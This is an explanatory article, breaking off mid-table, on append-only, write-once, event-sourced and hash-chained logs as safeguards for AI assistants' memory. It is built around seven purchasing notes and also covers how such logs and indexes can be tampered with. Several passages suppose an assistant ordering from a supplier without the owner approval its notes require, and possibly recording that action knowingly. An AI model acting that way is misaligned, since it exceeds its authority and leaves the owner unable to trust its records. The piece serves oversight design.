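# Append-only and tamper-evident logs as precedents for AI memory

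## What is an append-only log, and why consider one for an AI assistant's memory?

An append-only log is a record that accepts new entries and never changes or removes old ones. For example, a server adds a line to its log file for each login or error and leaves the earlier lines unchanged. Entries are numbered in the order they arrive. Investigators depend on logs to reconstruct events, which makes logs a target. *SealFS* (Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz, 2021) says that intruders usually forge log files after a break-in to hide or fake evidence. A tamper-evident log lets an outsider detect when somebody has changed or removed an old entry.

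Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have given their AI assistants a memory, a store of text that carries facts and instructions from one conversation to the next. The assistant or a background program can often rewrite that text. An append-only log would prevent such rewriting, and a tamper-evident log would make it detectable.

### The parties to a log

The writer decides what an entry says and whether to submit it. The keeper stores the log and answers requests for entries, and readers use them. An auditor checks whether the log still contains its earlier entries unchanged, and can do this without understanding them. A monitor has to understand the entries because the job is to look for any that should not be there. One person or program can fill several of these roles.

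In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) describe a model in which many clients send entries to a central, "totally untrusted" logger that keeps the log, and auditors query the logger afterwards. Clients and auditors have very little storage, so they cannot hold a full copy of the log to compare against. The model also requires at least one auditor to be incorruptible.

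### What an assistant's memory is

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, does not by itself carry anything over from one conversation to the next. For an assistant to remember a customer's address, its software has to save the address as text and give it to the model again in a later session. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) defines the memory of an agent (a model that acts through tools) as "a compact record distilled from earlier interactions", stored for later use. This record affects the model's output only when it is retrieved. In the formal description in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026), the output depends on the model's current observations and whatever a query fetches from the store, while the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same.

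The model that reads an AI assistant's memory often writes to it too. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a store in which the host program adds entries at a user's request and the agent adds observations it decides are worth keeping. A search step then selects a limited number of entries for the next prompt.

Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, shows how much editing power the writer can have. Claude works on a directory of files with six commands, which are view, create, replace, insert, delete and rename. In the documentation's example, a replacement changes "Favorite color: blue" to "Favorite color: green". If the command leaves out the new text, it deletes the old text. A standing instruction tells the model to view its memory directory before doing anything else. But Claude only requests these operations, and the developer's application carries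 them out on storage that the developer controls. This design therefore already separates the writer from the keeper, and the application could in principle save the old version before making a change.

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of memory in the programming assistant Claude Code: instruction files that the user writes and notes that Claude writes for itself. The notes are plain text files, which the user can edit or delete at any time.

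OpenAI has moved further towards automatic rewriting. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version of ChatGPT's memory, in April 2024, saved notes during a conversation, mostly on strong cues such as a request to remember something. These notes went stale. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats, and in 2026 it built a new memory system on that process. The new system can revise "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Most users would want that revision, and the original chat remains in their history unless they delete it. The memory itself is harder to inspect. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes the summary that users can read as a high-level view that may omit details, though some plans offer a version history for individually saved memories.

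### Seven notes about purchasing

Consider a small firm whose assistant orders supplies and keeps notes as it goes. After some weeks the memory holds seven entries.

| Entry | Text | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| d0 | Deliver to the Mill Street address. | The owner |
| d1 | No single order above 2,000 euros. | The owner |
| d2 | Preferred supplier: Supplier A. | The owner |
| d3 | Ask the owner before any order from Supplier B. | The owner |
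| d4 | New delivery address: Station Road. | The owner |
| d5 | Supplier A has delivered late twice. | The assistant, from delivery records |
| d6 | Order placed with Supplier B. | The assistant, after placing the order |

Entry d3 is the one someone might want to delete. Supplier B's sales staff would benefit, and so would an employee who finds the approval step tiresome. If nobody asked the owner before placing the order in d6, the order broke the rule in d3, but it would look proper if d3 were deleted.

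Suppose the notes are kept in an ordinary file and d3 is missing. The owner wants to know why the order went to Supplier B. The assistant may never have written the instruction down. Somebody may have deleted it before the order, so that the model never saw it, or afterwards, to cover up the mistake. The remaining six notes are equally consistent with all three explanations. A later session of the same model cannot tell which is true either, because it has only the file to work from, and it may well order from Supplier B again.

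An AI assistant's memory can lose information without anyone intending harm. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test in which researchers scattered 20 project constraints through an 88-turn conversation and had a model summarize it three times. Across five runs, an average of 53% of the constraints were missing at the end, including a client's veto on software closely related to d3. The model continued with ordinary defaults and gave no sign of uncertainty about what it had lost. The test used a single conversation, and the summaries replaced a session's working context, not a stored memory file, but stored memory has a similar weakness. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) followed agents that repeatedly condensed their past work into a bank of textual lessons, and found that each round dropped useful details and introduced spurious rules.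 In one experiment, GPT-5.4 worked on 19 puzzles that it could solve without memory, and its accuracy fell sharply as the rewriting continued.

When a system overwrites a fact with a wrong value, the correct value can't be recovered from its memory. *MoM* (2026) criticizes several systems on these grounds because they decide a fact's current value when they write it and keep nothing that would let them reverse a wrong decision.

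The loss matters more for an assistant that acts than for one that only answers questions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, argues that stored text comes to authorize later behaviour. For example, a saved preference can silently determine the details of an action. Entries d1 and d3 work this way, limiting what the assistant may do with the firm's money. The survey also found that researchers had focused more on accumulating and retrieving stored state than on governing it or recovering from errors in it.

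To judge a past action fairly, we also need to know when the memory recorded a fact. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes valid time, when a value was true, from recording time, when the memory recorded it. Suppose the firm moved on Monday and the owner mentioned it on Wednesday. An order sent to Mill Street on Tuesday went to the wrong place, but it was correct according to everything the assistant had on record. A log with dated entries would show this, whereas a file in which d4 has overwritten d0 would not. Even without dates, a log preserves the order in which the notes arrived.

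A log of the notes would still not show what was in the model's prompt when it acted. Claude Code, for example, starts a session by loading only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main file of notes Claude has written, whichever limit comes first. Entry d3 could be intact in the memory but missing from the prompt that led to the order. Checking this would require a separate log of what the assistant retrieved.

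### Preventing a change and detecting one

A store can protect a record by making changes impossible, for instance with a device that rejects every command to overwrite. It can also allow changes but give outsiders a way to detect them. Crosby and Wallach chose detection because they considered it impractical to stop whoever keeps digital records from destroying or altering them.

Crosby and Wallach write that "tamper-evidence requires auditing". A keeper that knows nobody will check a particular entry can alter it without risk. An auditor may learn that the log has changed since last week, but can recover d3 only from a second copy.

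The tools for detecting changes come from cryptography. A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 hexadecimal characters whether the input is one word or a whole library. The same text always gives the same hash. If someone changes "any order" in d3 to "any large order", the new hash looks unrelated to the old one. Nobody knows a feasible way to find a second text with the same SHA-256 hash, so an owner who recorded the hash of d3 in March can check in June whether an entry still matches the original word for word.

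A digital signature shows who vouched for a text, which a hash cannot do because anyone can compute one. The signer uses a secret key to produce a signature for one exact text, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to verify it. Crosby and Wallach's guarantees depend on the usual assumptions that an attacker can neither forge signatures nor find two inputs with the same hash.

A commitment is a hash that depends on every entry in the log so far, usually signed by the keeper. In Crosby and Wallach's scheme, the keeper signs and publishes a new commitment, tied to the entry's number, each time it adds an entry. After d6, the firm's owner would hold one short value that fixes the wording and order of all seven notes. No log without d3 would match it, and the signature would prevent the keeper from denying having issued it. Someone other than the keeper must have the value before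 the log is altered, because a keeper with the only copy could compute a new commitment for the altered log and present that instead. This is why the scheme requires clients to pass each commitment on to auditors immediately.

### Four questions for any design

For any store that might hold the purchasing notes, we can ask whether it keeps the old entries, whether it keeps their order, whether the record is complete, and whether the record is true.

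An append-only log keeps the original wording of each entry. A summary that turned d3 into "the owner likes to hear about Supplier B" would preserve the topic but lose the rule. But keeping everything causes problems when facts change. Entries d0 and d4 now give different addresses, and only one is right. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents with append-only memories did worse than agents with no memory once earlier facts had reversed.

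The sequence of entries determines which address is current and whether the order to Supplier B broke a rule. Because d3 comes before d6, the instruction was already on record when the assistant placed the order. If the two entries were swapped, the assistant would appear to have ordered before hearing of the rule.

A log is complete if it contains everything that belonged in it. An assistant that can't erase entries can still fail to record something. If the owner gave the instruction about Supplier B by telephone and the assistant never wrote it down, the log would hold six entries and every hash and signature would check out, but the rule would be missing.

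An append-only log also does not ensure that its entries are true. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the long-term stores of two current agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, for proposals that the user had never acknowledged. The agents had recorded 86 to 100% of the stored proposals as confirmed information or as facts about the user. If the assistant had once suggested Supplier A and the owner had ignored the suggestion, d2 might look exactly as it does above, and an append-only log would preserve the mistake.

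Labelling entries by source helps with part of this, since a reader can then separate what the owner said from what the assistant inferred. The labels do not show that the content is correct. In *PerMIT*, a memory design that admits untrusted content only after an explicit confirmation, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) write that trust in their system "denotes provenance and authorization, not factual correctness". Crosby and Wallach likewise accept that a malicious client could "insert garbage" into the log. Their guarantee applies once an entry is in the log, after which nobody can hide or alter it without risking discovery.

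## What does write-once storage guarantee, and on whom does the guarantee depend?

Write-once storage, also called WORM ("write once, read many"), prevents data from being changed after it is written. This protection can come from the physics of a disc, a file-system setting or a cloud company's software. Someone can bypass it in each case, but who that is depends on the type of protection.

### Discs that take one recording

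A recordable CD has a layer of dye that a laser changes permanently. A drive can add data to an unused part of the disc, but it can't restore the dye. If the purchasing firm kept d0 to d6 on such a disc, neither the assistant nor the firm's system administrator would have a command to erase d3.

But the firm owns the disc. Someone there could copy six of the seven notes to a blank disc, destroy the original and put the copy in its place. The new disc would be just as unalterable as the old one. Hsu and Ong (2004), in *Fossilization*, a white paper from IBM's research division, argue that destroying records on a large scale would be conspicuous and might be taken as a sign of guilt. They also suggest physical security and a mirror copy at a remote site. This is less reassuring for a seven-line memory file than for a bank's archive, because a substitution in such a small file could easily go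 unnoticed.

Keeping a record's data on write-once (WORM) storage does not by itself stop someone from altering the record. Computers store a file as blocks and keep a list of which blocks belong to the file and in what order. Hsu and Ong describe a record made of blocks 1, 2, 3 and 4 on WORM storage, with the list on rewritable storage. An attacker writes a new block, 3', and edits the list to 1, 2, 3', 4. The original block 3 is untouched, but every reader now gets a different record. The list therefore has to be write-once too, as do details such as the record's creation date.

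By 2004, several products sold as write-once (WORM) storage relied on complex software to block overwriting. Hsu and Ong thought this too weak for records that insiders had reason to alter. They wanted a small component in custom hardware or firmware to enforce the rule, because such a component is easier to verify and fewer people know how to attack it. If only software prevents overwriting, anyone who can replace that software or connect the disks to another computer may be able to rewrite them.

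A disc has no retention period, so it holds d3 until the dye decays or somebody breaks the disc. If the owner needs to erase one note, perhaps because it contains a private telephone number, the firm has to copy the other notes to a new disc and destroy the old one, as a forger would.

### Append-only files

On Linux, an administrator can use the `chattr` command to mark a file as append-only. According to the command's manual page, *chattr(1)*, programs can then open the file for writing only in append mode, which puts new data at the end. Claude's replace command would fail on such a file, since changing "blue" to "green" means writing in the middle. The application would have to add a line with the new colour instead.

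Only the superuser (the account with full control of the computer) or a program with one particular privilege can set or clear the mark. According to Ubuntu's manual, the restriction applies even to the superuser while the mark is on. This prevents accidental changes by an administrator but does little to stop deliberate ones, because the administrator can clear the mark, delete d3 and set the mark again. The file will then look as protected as before. A separate record of the administrator's commands might reveal the change, if the administrator can't edit that record too.

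The mark has no end date, so it protects the file until someone with the privilege removes it. An assistant running under an ordinary account can add notes but can't remove any. If the firm runs the assistant as the superuser and lets it type commands, the assistant can clear the mark itself. Whoever owns the machine can also start it from another disk and take control of the files.

### Cloud locks with an end date

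AWS, Amazon's cloud division, can store several versions of a file and lets customers lock a version for a retention period in one of two modes. In governance mode, only users to whom the customer has given a special permission can overwrite or delete the locked version. In compliance mode, no user can delete it, not even the root user, who has full control of the customer's account. Nobody can shorten the retention period or switch to the weaker mode, though users with the right permission can extend it.

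Compliance mode prevents the firm's administrator from erasing d3. According to KodeKloud's training guide *Amazon Simple Storage Service (Amazon S3)*, the only remaining way to remove a locked object is to delete the entire AWS account. The firm would then lose everything else it stored there, which would be hard to hide. Amazon could also interfere in principle, because it runs the machines and the software that enforces the lock. Amazon's promise in its documentation covers what account users can do, and the customer can't inspect the machines to confirm it.

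A firm can avoid depending on a cloud provider by running its own storage software. *Object Lock* describes the same two modes in a Hewlett Packard Enterprise product, where even the administrative user can't delete an object early in compliance mode. But if the firm runs this software on its own hardware, its staff have physical access to the disks.

When a retention period ends, the lock lapses. The object remains in storage, but anyone with ordinary delete permission can remove it. Suppose the firm locks each note for 90 days and the assistant records d3 on 1 March. From 30 May an employee could delete d3, even though the owner never withdrew the rule about Supplier B. In HPE's system, lengthening the standard period in April would not extend d3's lock, because the change applies only to objects stored afterwards. Somebody would have to extend the lock on d3 itself.

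A fixed retention period suits invoices because a firm knows in advance how long it must legally keep them, but a standing instruction has no such end date. AWS also offers a "legal hold" with no end date, which KodeKloud recommends for cases such as litigation, where nobody knows how long the record will be needed. A user with the right permission can lift the hold, so the firm must still trust an administrator. If the firm instead used a very long compliance lock, it could not remove a note that should never have been stored.

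### The SEC's rule for broker-dealers

The best-known legal use of WORM storage is Rule 17a-4(f) of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The rule applies to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account. The SEC adopted it in 1997, largely with optical discs in mind. Broker-dealers that chose to keep their required records electronically had to store them exclusively in a "non-rewriteable, non-erasable format".

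Firms ended up with two sets of records. Their working systems changed with every trade, while their WORM systems held static snapshots that were harder to search. The SEC acknowledged in *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), the release that amended the rule, that its staff did not usually ask for the WORM copies unless they suspected alteration. LPL Financial, a brokerage, told the SEC that its WORM system was expensive and served only to comply with the rule.

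Since the amendments, a firm can choose between WORM storage and an audit trail, a history of changes from which it can re-create the original of any record that somebody has modified or deleted. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a guide for small firms, lists what the trail must contain:

- every modification and deletion of a record or any part of it
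- the date and time of each action that creates, modifies or deletes the record
- the identity of the person who did it, where applicable
- any other information needed to show that the record is authentic and to re-create the original

Broker-dealers had to comply from 3 May 2023. Under the same rule, the purchasing assistant's current file could give only Station Road as the delivery address, as long as the history kept the Mill Street entry and showed who changed it and when. Someone could delete d3 from the current file, but the history would have to record the deletion and preserve d3's wording.

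Trade associations had asked for a looser standard of "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because it wanted a standard it could test by checking whether a firm can produce the original record. It also said that the audit trail was designed to protect records as well as WORM does. That seems a little generous, because the firm's own software writes the trail, and an administrator who can alter the records may be able to alter their history too. A firm that drops its WORM system may also lose the separate copy that SEC staff turned to when they suspected tampering.

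The SEC can make up for some of this with legal powers. A broker-dealer must name an executive officer or an outside party with independent access to the records, who must agree in writing to give regulators what they need to obtain them. A cloud provider that holds the records can also agree in writing not to impede an examination.

The rule also depends on a clear definition of which records count. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains that the audit trail covers final records and not drafts. A firm needs a trail for its daily list of purchases and sales, but not for each update during the day. An AI assistant's memory has no obvious equivalent of the daily list. If the purchasing firm treated only a nightly summary of the assistant's notes as final, the assistant could leave d3 out of the summary and the trail would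 contain no deletion.

### An intact record that no search returns

Hsu and Ong mainly criticized the industry for concentrating on storage and neglecting how people find records. Nobody reads everything in a large archive, so people use a search program, which consults an index that lists terms and the records containing each one. If the index is rewritable, an attacker can hide a record without changing the record itself.

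Here is part of an index to the seven purchasing notes, before and after somebody tampers with it.

| Search term | Original index | Altered index |
|---|---|---|
| address | d0, d4 | d0, d4 |
| Supplier A | d2, d5 | d2, d5 |
| Supplier B | d3, d6 | d6 |

Entry d3 is still on the disc, and its hash still matches the one the owner recorded in March. But a search for "Supplier B" now returns only the order. A careful attacker would also remove d3 from the lists for "owner" and "order". If d3 had been missing from the "Supplier B" list before the order, the same search would have returned nothing, and the assistant would have had no reason to ask the owner first.

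Zhu and Hsu (2005), in *Fossilized Index*, applied this objection to the SEC rule then in force. They argued that regulators and firms relied on WORM storage to make records trustworthy, but that the volume of records and the demand for quick answers made indexes unavoidable. The index therefore needs to be write-once as well. An ordinary index can't simply be moved to WORM storage, because it typically keeps its terms sorted and has to rearrange old entries to fit new ones. Hsu and Ong required that adding a record never affect how a search reaches earlier ones.

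Zhu and Hsu's solution was a tree whose entries never move. A hash of the search key determines a fixed path through the tree, with one possible slot at each level. A new index entry goes into the first empty slot on its path, and if all the slots are full, the tree grows another level underneath. A search follows the same path. Once d3 has its slot, later entries can only go into other slots, so nobody can detach d3 from the index without defeating the WORM storage.

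With seven notes, the owner could ignore the index and read the whole disc. Hsu and Ong grant that this used to be a real safeguard. Saving a newer version of a file on a recordable CD did not destroy the older one, and a reader could find it by scanning everything. They thought this impractical for large archives, and it becomes impractical for an assistant once its memory no longer fits in a prompt and it must rely on search. Even a search that can always reach d3 may rank it below newer notes, so a writer who can't erase d3 could still make it hard to find by adding more notes.

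Cloud locks have a similar gap. A lock protects one version of an object, but the store still accepts newer versions under the same name and returns the newest when a request doesn't specify a version. An employee could upload a copy of the notes without d3, and the assistant would read that copy even though the locked version still existed.

Records can also change on their way to the reader. Hsu and Ong describe software installed between the archive and an investigator that filters or modifies selected records. With Claude's memory tool, a tampered version of the developer's application could leave out every line that mentions Supplier B.

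Hsu and Ong propose that investigators use their own software to read the storage directly, or that the archive's owner publish the retrieval code for others to examine. They also suggest a program that searches for each record right after it is stored and compares the result with the original. For d3, this would confirm that a search for "Supplier B" worked on the day the assistant wrote the note. To catch someone altering the index in April, the program would have to keep repeating the search.

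Hsu and Ong largely trust firms to write accurate records in the first place, partly because people seldom know at the time which record they will later want to change. This is less reassuring when an assistant writes its own notes, because it could already have known when it recorded d6 that it had ordered without asking.

### What an outsider can check

Suppose the firm's accountant wants to know whether anyone has removed a note since March. If the notes are on a CD, she can establish that nobody can rewrite the disc, but not that it is the same disc the firm had in March. If they are on a Linux server, she can see that the append-only mark is on today, but not whether someone turned it off for a minute last week.

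An object lock gives her more, because with access to the firm's account she can look up the lock on each version and when it ends. She has to trust AWS's answer, but the answer is still useful if she distrusts the firm and not Amazon, since Amazon has little reason to conceal a note about Supplier B. She would be worse off if the company that supplied the assistant also stored its memory, because a company responsible for its product's mistakes might want some notes to disappear.

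The SEC can demand records and punish a firm that fails to produce them. The accountant has no such power, so she needs evidence the keeper could not have altered, such as her own copy of the notes or a commitment she received in March. Cryptographic logs build on such commitments to give her proofs she can check without trusting the keeper.

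## If entries never change, how are mistakes corrected and current facts known?

The firm's log contains two delivery addresses, Mill Street in d0 and Station Road in d4, and an assistant placing an order needs only the current one. Software built with event sourcing can work out the current address without changing old entries. It records every change as a new entry (an "event") and computes the current state, called a projection, by reading the entries in order.

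*Event Sourcing* (Fowler, 2005) explained the method with a program that tracks ships. An ordinary tracker stores only where each ship is now, so when the King Roy reaches Hong Kong, the program overwrites its departure from San Francisco. An event-sourced tracker stores the departure and the arrival and derives the ship's location from them. Fowler admitted that a simple list of past ports would also preserve the history. But event sourcing requires every change to the state to go through an entry, so anyone can discard the state and rebuild it from the log.

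Pat Helland, a database engineer, made a similar point about databases in his ACM Queue article *Immutability Changes Everything* (2015). Database software records each change in a transaction log, and the database holds only the latest value of each record. He wrote that "the truth is the log" and that the database is a cache of part of it.

### Computing the current facts

The whole method rests on one formula:

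state after entry n = apply(state after entry n−1, entry n)

"Apply" stands for the program's rules for how each kind of entry changes the state. The program starts with an empty state and processes the purchasing notes one at a time.

| Entry applied | What changes in the current state |
|---|---|
| d0 | Delivery address: Mill Street |
| d1 | Limit per order: 2,000 euros |
| d2 | Preferred supplier: Supplier A |
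| d3 | Supplier B: ask the owner first |
| d4 | Delivery address: Station Road, replacing Mill Street |
| d5 | Late deliveries by Supplier A: two |
| d6 | Orders placed: one, with Supplier B |

After d6 the state contains a single address, Station Road, and the rule about Supplier B still applies. Anyone who wants the old address can read d0 in the log.

The program has to detect that d4 is about the same thing as d0. This is easy if each entry has a type, such as "set delivery address", and harder if the entries are free-form sentences. Some rules also involve judgement. One programmer might let two late deliveries cancel Supplier A's preferred status, while another might leave d2 in force until the owner says otherwise. The same seven entries would then produce two different memories, so an intact log does not by itself determine what the assistant will read.

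The program must also give the same result each time it reads the same log. If it ignores late deliveries more than six months old and uses the computer's clock to calculate their age, the state will change even though nobody has added an entry. ActiveGraph, a system for running agents described in *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026), requires programs to take the time from the entries. If the result is repeatable, anyone with the log can rebuild the state and compare it with the one in use. *ESAA* (2026) reports doing this, using hashes for the comparison, in two software projects with logs of 49 and 86 events.

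### Correcting and withdrawing entries

Accountants have long worked under the same restriction. Helland points out that they correct a ledger by adding a new entry, never by erasing an old one. Programmers call this a compensating entry. If one of Supplier A's two late deliveries was late only because the firm had given it the old address, the assistant would add d7, "Correction to d5: Supplier A has delivered late once." The current count would drop to one, and both d5 and d7 would stay in the log. Someone judging the order in d6 could then see that the assistant chose Supplier B when the count was still two.

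Some entries are easier to reverse than others. In Fowler's example, a program can undo "add $10 to Martin's account" by subtracting $10, but "set Martin's account to $110" does not include the earlier balance. Entry d4 likewise gives the new address but not the old one on Mill Street. To undo it, the program must either reread d0 or have saved the old address when it added d4.

If the owner no longer wants the approval rule, a new entry, d8, can mark d3 as withdrawn. An entry like d8 is called a tombstone. The program drops the rule from the current state, but d3 stays readable in the log. The assistant stops asking about Supplier B, just as it would if d3 had been erased. An employee who can add tombstones but not delete entries could therefore still disable the rule, although the tombstone would remain as evidence.

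A new entry also can't reverse an action outside the log. If the order in d6 was a mistake, somebody has to cancel it with Supplier B and then record the cancellation. A poorly written program might also place the order again when it reaches d6 while rebuilding the state. Fowler's remedy is to send all outgoing messages through a gateway, a single component that blocks them during a rebuild.

### Recovering an earlier state

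To find what the assistant had on record at an earlier point, the program applies only the entries up to that point. After d3, the delivery address is Mill Street. After d5, just before the order, it is Station Road, and the state includes the instruction to ask the owner about Supplier B. That instruction was therefore in force when the assistant ordered. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent system built around this idea, in which replaying, rewinding and branching a session all use the same computation, each on a different opening stretch of the log.

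This works well only if each entry has both the date the event happened and the date it was recorded. Fowler's sample program stores both.

The program that reads the log may have changed as well. Fowler suggested that after fixing a bug, programmers could reprocess the old events to get the state that should have existed. An investigator usually wants the state the program produced at the time. Suppose the March version of the program had a bug that skipped any note beginning with "Ask". If the investigator replays the log with the corrected June version, the state before d6 will include d3, which the assistant never received. The firm therefore needs to keep the March program as well as the March entries. Fowler also suggested, partly as speculation, recording changes to the processing rules as events, and Nakajima's ActiveGraph does this for an agent's rules.

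ActiveGraph can also copy a log up to a chosen event and continue from there on a separate branch. The firm could branch just before d6, put d3 at the top of the prompt and see whether the assistant asks the owner this time. A single run would be weak evidence, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt.

### The cost of keeping everything

Rereading a single session's log to rebuild the current state takes very little time. In *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK*, Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) measured this for their toolkit for building programming agents, using 433 sessions with 39,870 events in total. Rebuilding the state took 4.1 milliseconds for the median session and 18.9 milliseconds for the longest, which had 358 events, while a call to a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds. The median session took up 380 kilobytes of storage.

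An assistant that serves a firm for years would accumulate far more events. At the rate of the longest OpenHands session, rereading a million events would take about 53 seconds, which is too slow to do before every order. The usual solution is a snapshot, a saved copy of the state at a particular entry. With a snapshot taken after d4, the program needs to apply only d5 and d6. Fowler described systems that take a snapshot every night and, after a crash, load it and replay the day's events.

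The firm can safely delete a snapshot as long as it has the log, because the program can compute another. Deleting the entries used to compute the snapshot is riskier. If the firm took a snapshot after d4 and then deleted d0 to d4 to save space, it would still know that deliveries go to Station Road, but it would lose the record of Mill Street, and nobody could check the snapshot against the original notes.

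Changes of format cause more trouble. When the firm opens a second office, every address entry will need an office name, which d0 and d4 lack. The program can carry code for both formats, translate old entries each time it reads them, or copy the whole log into the new format. Programmers can also edit the old entries in place, which keeps the program simple but means the log is no longer append-only.

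The problem can arise quickly. *ESAA-Conversational* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes a shared memory for several programming agents in which some early entries had no identifier for the entry or for the agent involved. When an agent searched the log by topic, the program did not filter these entries properly, and the developer had to add code to handle them.

Deletion is even harder, because append-only logs are designed to prevent it. If a note contains a private telephone number, a tombstone removes the number from the current state but leaves it readable in the log. One solution is crypto-shredding, in which the software encrypts each person's data with a separate key and destroys that key to delete the data. arc42's *event sourcing*, a reference page for software architects, recommends a drill to confirm that nobody can recover the data from the log, the snapshots or the projections.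 An assistant's memory needs particular care, because a model may have copied the telephone number into a summary that wasn't encrypted with that key. ESAA-Conversational stores the literal text of conversations and has no tool for removing sensitive passages, so users have to remove them by hand.

The projection can also be out of date for a time after an entry is added. Fowler warned that in large systems, the computers that answer queries may lag behind the one that accepts changes. If the owner adds d3 and the assistant reads a projection from a few seconds earlier, it may order from Supplier B without asking. The firm can avoid this by having the software update the projection before each purchase.

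### A log behind the memory or beside it

Fowler noted that the official record can be either the log or the current state. If it is the current state, programs edit that state directly, and the log may be used only for audits. arc42 recommends a plain audit log as the cheaper choice when a firm needs the history only for compliance. For an AI assistant's memory, the choice of official record determines whether someone can change what the assistant reads without leaving an entry in the log.

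With Claude's memory tool, the developer's application could add every command to an append-only log and still keep the notes in ordinary files. An employee could then delete d3 in a text editor. Since the deletion did not go through the application, the log would have no entry for it. The assistant would read the six remaining notes and order from Supplier B, while the log still showed seven. Rebuilding the notes from the log would reveal the difference only if somebody compared the rebuilt notes with the files.

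A firm can close part of this gap by keeping the notes in a database and building the log from the database's record of changes (change data capture). The log would then include every edit that a program made through the database. But arc42 points out that such a log records changed rows without the intent behind them. It would show that the line about Supplier B disappeared, but not whether the owner had withdrawn the rule.

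If the software computes the notes from the log, the employee's edit damages only a copy, and the next rebuild restores d3. Until then, the assistant reads the altered copy. ESAA-Conversational follows this design. It keeps the log in one file and computes four others from it, including a list of decisions and a handoff note for an agent that takes over. Users are not supposed to edit these four files. Each command that records a decision or a task also recomputes them, so an unauthorized edit should last only until the next such command.

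Someone with access to the log file could still rewrite d3, and every later projection would then contain the new wording. Event sourcing is a convention that programs follow, so it does not physically prevent such an edit. ESAA-Conversational has no signatures, and no hash chain to expose the rewrite. Dos Santos Filho therefore claims only "operational" auditability, which covers what the system captured and recorded, and leaves stronger "forensic" guarantees to a future version.

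OpenHands combines the two arrangements. It appends the agent's messages and actions to a log, but keeps some settings in a separate file that it rewrites whenever they change. One of these settings determines when the agent needs the user's approval, as d3 does for the purchasing assistant. When a session resumes, the software loads this file and then replays the events. Somebody could probably switch off the approval step by altering the file, without changing any event in the log.

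### When a language model computes the projection

An ordinary program produces the same delivery address from d4 every time. AI memory systems often use a language model for this step, as ChatGPT's background process does when it condenses past chats. "Apply" is then a call to a model, which may produce different text from the same entries. Even with an undamaged log, one rebuild might include "Ask the owner before ordering from Supplier B", and the next might omit that instruction and mention Supplier B only as an alternative to Supplier A. The summarizing test described earlier suggests that such omissions could be common.

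Fowler dealt with a similar problem in 2005. If a program looks up an exchange rate on 5 December and replays the event on 20 December, it needs the 5 December rate. He proposed saving the answer to every outside query and reusing it during replay. Nakajima's ActiveGraph applies this to language models. It stores each response under a hash of the full request, which covers the instructions, messages, model name, available tools and required output format. When a replay reaches the same request, the software returns the stored response instead of calling the model again.

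Nakajima's demonstration, an investment research task on three fictional companies, produced 671 events with 103 model calls. Repeated runs gave identical logs because every run used recorded responses. The demonstration shows that the record-keeping works, but Nakajima does not claim that it makes agents better at their tasks.

Saving the responses makes a faulty summary repeatable but doesn't correct it. If a model leaves d3 out of a summary of d0 to d6 and the software saves that summary as a new entry, every replay will return the same faulty summary. The owner can find out when the rule was dropped, but an assistant that reads only the summary will keep ordering from Supplier B without asking.

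When the history of a long OpenHands session grows too large for the model, a component called the condenser replaces some events with a summary. The software saves the summary in the log, along with a record of which events it dropped, and applies these changes each time it prepares a prompt. The full log remains on disk. Wang and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the default condenser cut the cost of model calls by up to half without lowering the agent's performance. This is encouraging for programming work, but an average score could hide the loss of a rule that matters only when the assistant deals with one supplier.

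Since d3 is still in the log, the firm can produce a better summary once somebody notices the omission. But it is hard to notice, because the summary reads well without d3. A safer design would have an ordinary program copy the owner's current instructions word for word into every prompt and let the model summarize only the rest. Entries d1 to d4 are short enough to add very little to each prompt, but a firm with thousands of instructions would have to choose which ones to include.

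ESAA-Conversational computes its projections without a language model. A program captures the conversation, and when an agent considers something a lasting decision, it records the decision and the reasons with a separate command. The program then lists these decisions. The system still relies on the agent's judgement when the agent writes an entry. Dos Santos Filho tried the system on its own development and collected 570 events. Of these, 562 were turns of conversation, so at most eight were recorded decisions or tasks.

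If an agent in this system never recorded the instruction about Supplier B as a decision, the owner's words would still be in the conversation log but not in the list of decisions. The order in d6 would be in the log only if the assistant or the owner mentioned it, because the system captures only visible conversation, not the agents' tool calls.

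## How does a hash chain reveal a rewritten entry?

An employee who can edit the firm's log file can rewrite d3 and leave the other six notes alone. Storing a separate hash beside each note would not help much, because the employee could replace d3's hash along with its text. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it, so a change to d3 changes every later hash too. The rule is:

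h(i) = H(h(i−1) || d(i))

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and d(i) is the text of entry i. The two bars mean that the program joins the previous hash and the new text end to end before hashing them. The first entry has no predecessor, so the program uses an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to the questions and answers in an AI conversation.

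### The chain on seven notes

SHA-256 is too complicated to work out by hand, but a toy rule can show how a change spreads. The rule multiplies the previous value by 7, adds the number of words in the new entry and keeps the last two digits. The starting value is 0 and d0 has six words, so its value is 7 × 0 + 6 = 6, written 06. d1 also has six words, so its value is 7 × 6 + 6 = 48.

Now suppose the employee changes "any order" in d3 to "any large order", which adds one word.

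| Entry | Words | Original chain | Chain with d3 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| d0 | 6 | 06 | 06 |
| d1 | 6 | 48 | 48 |
| d2 | 4 | 40 | 40 |
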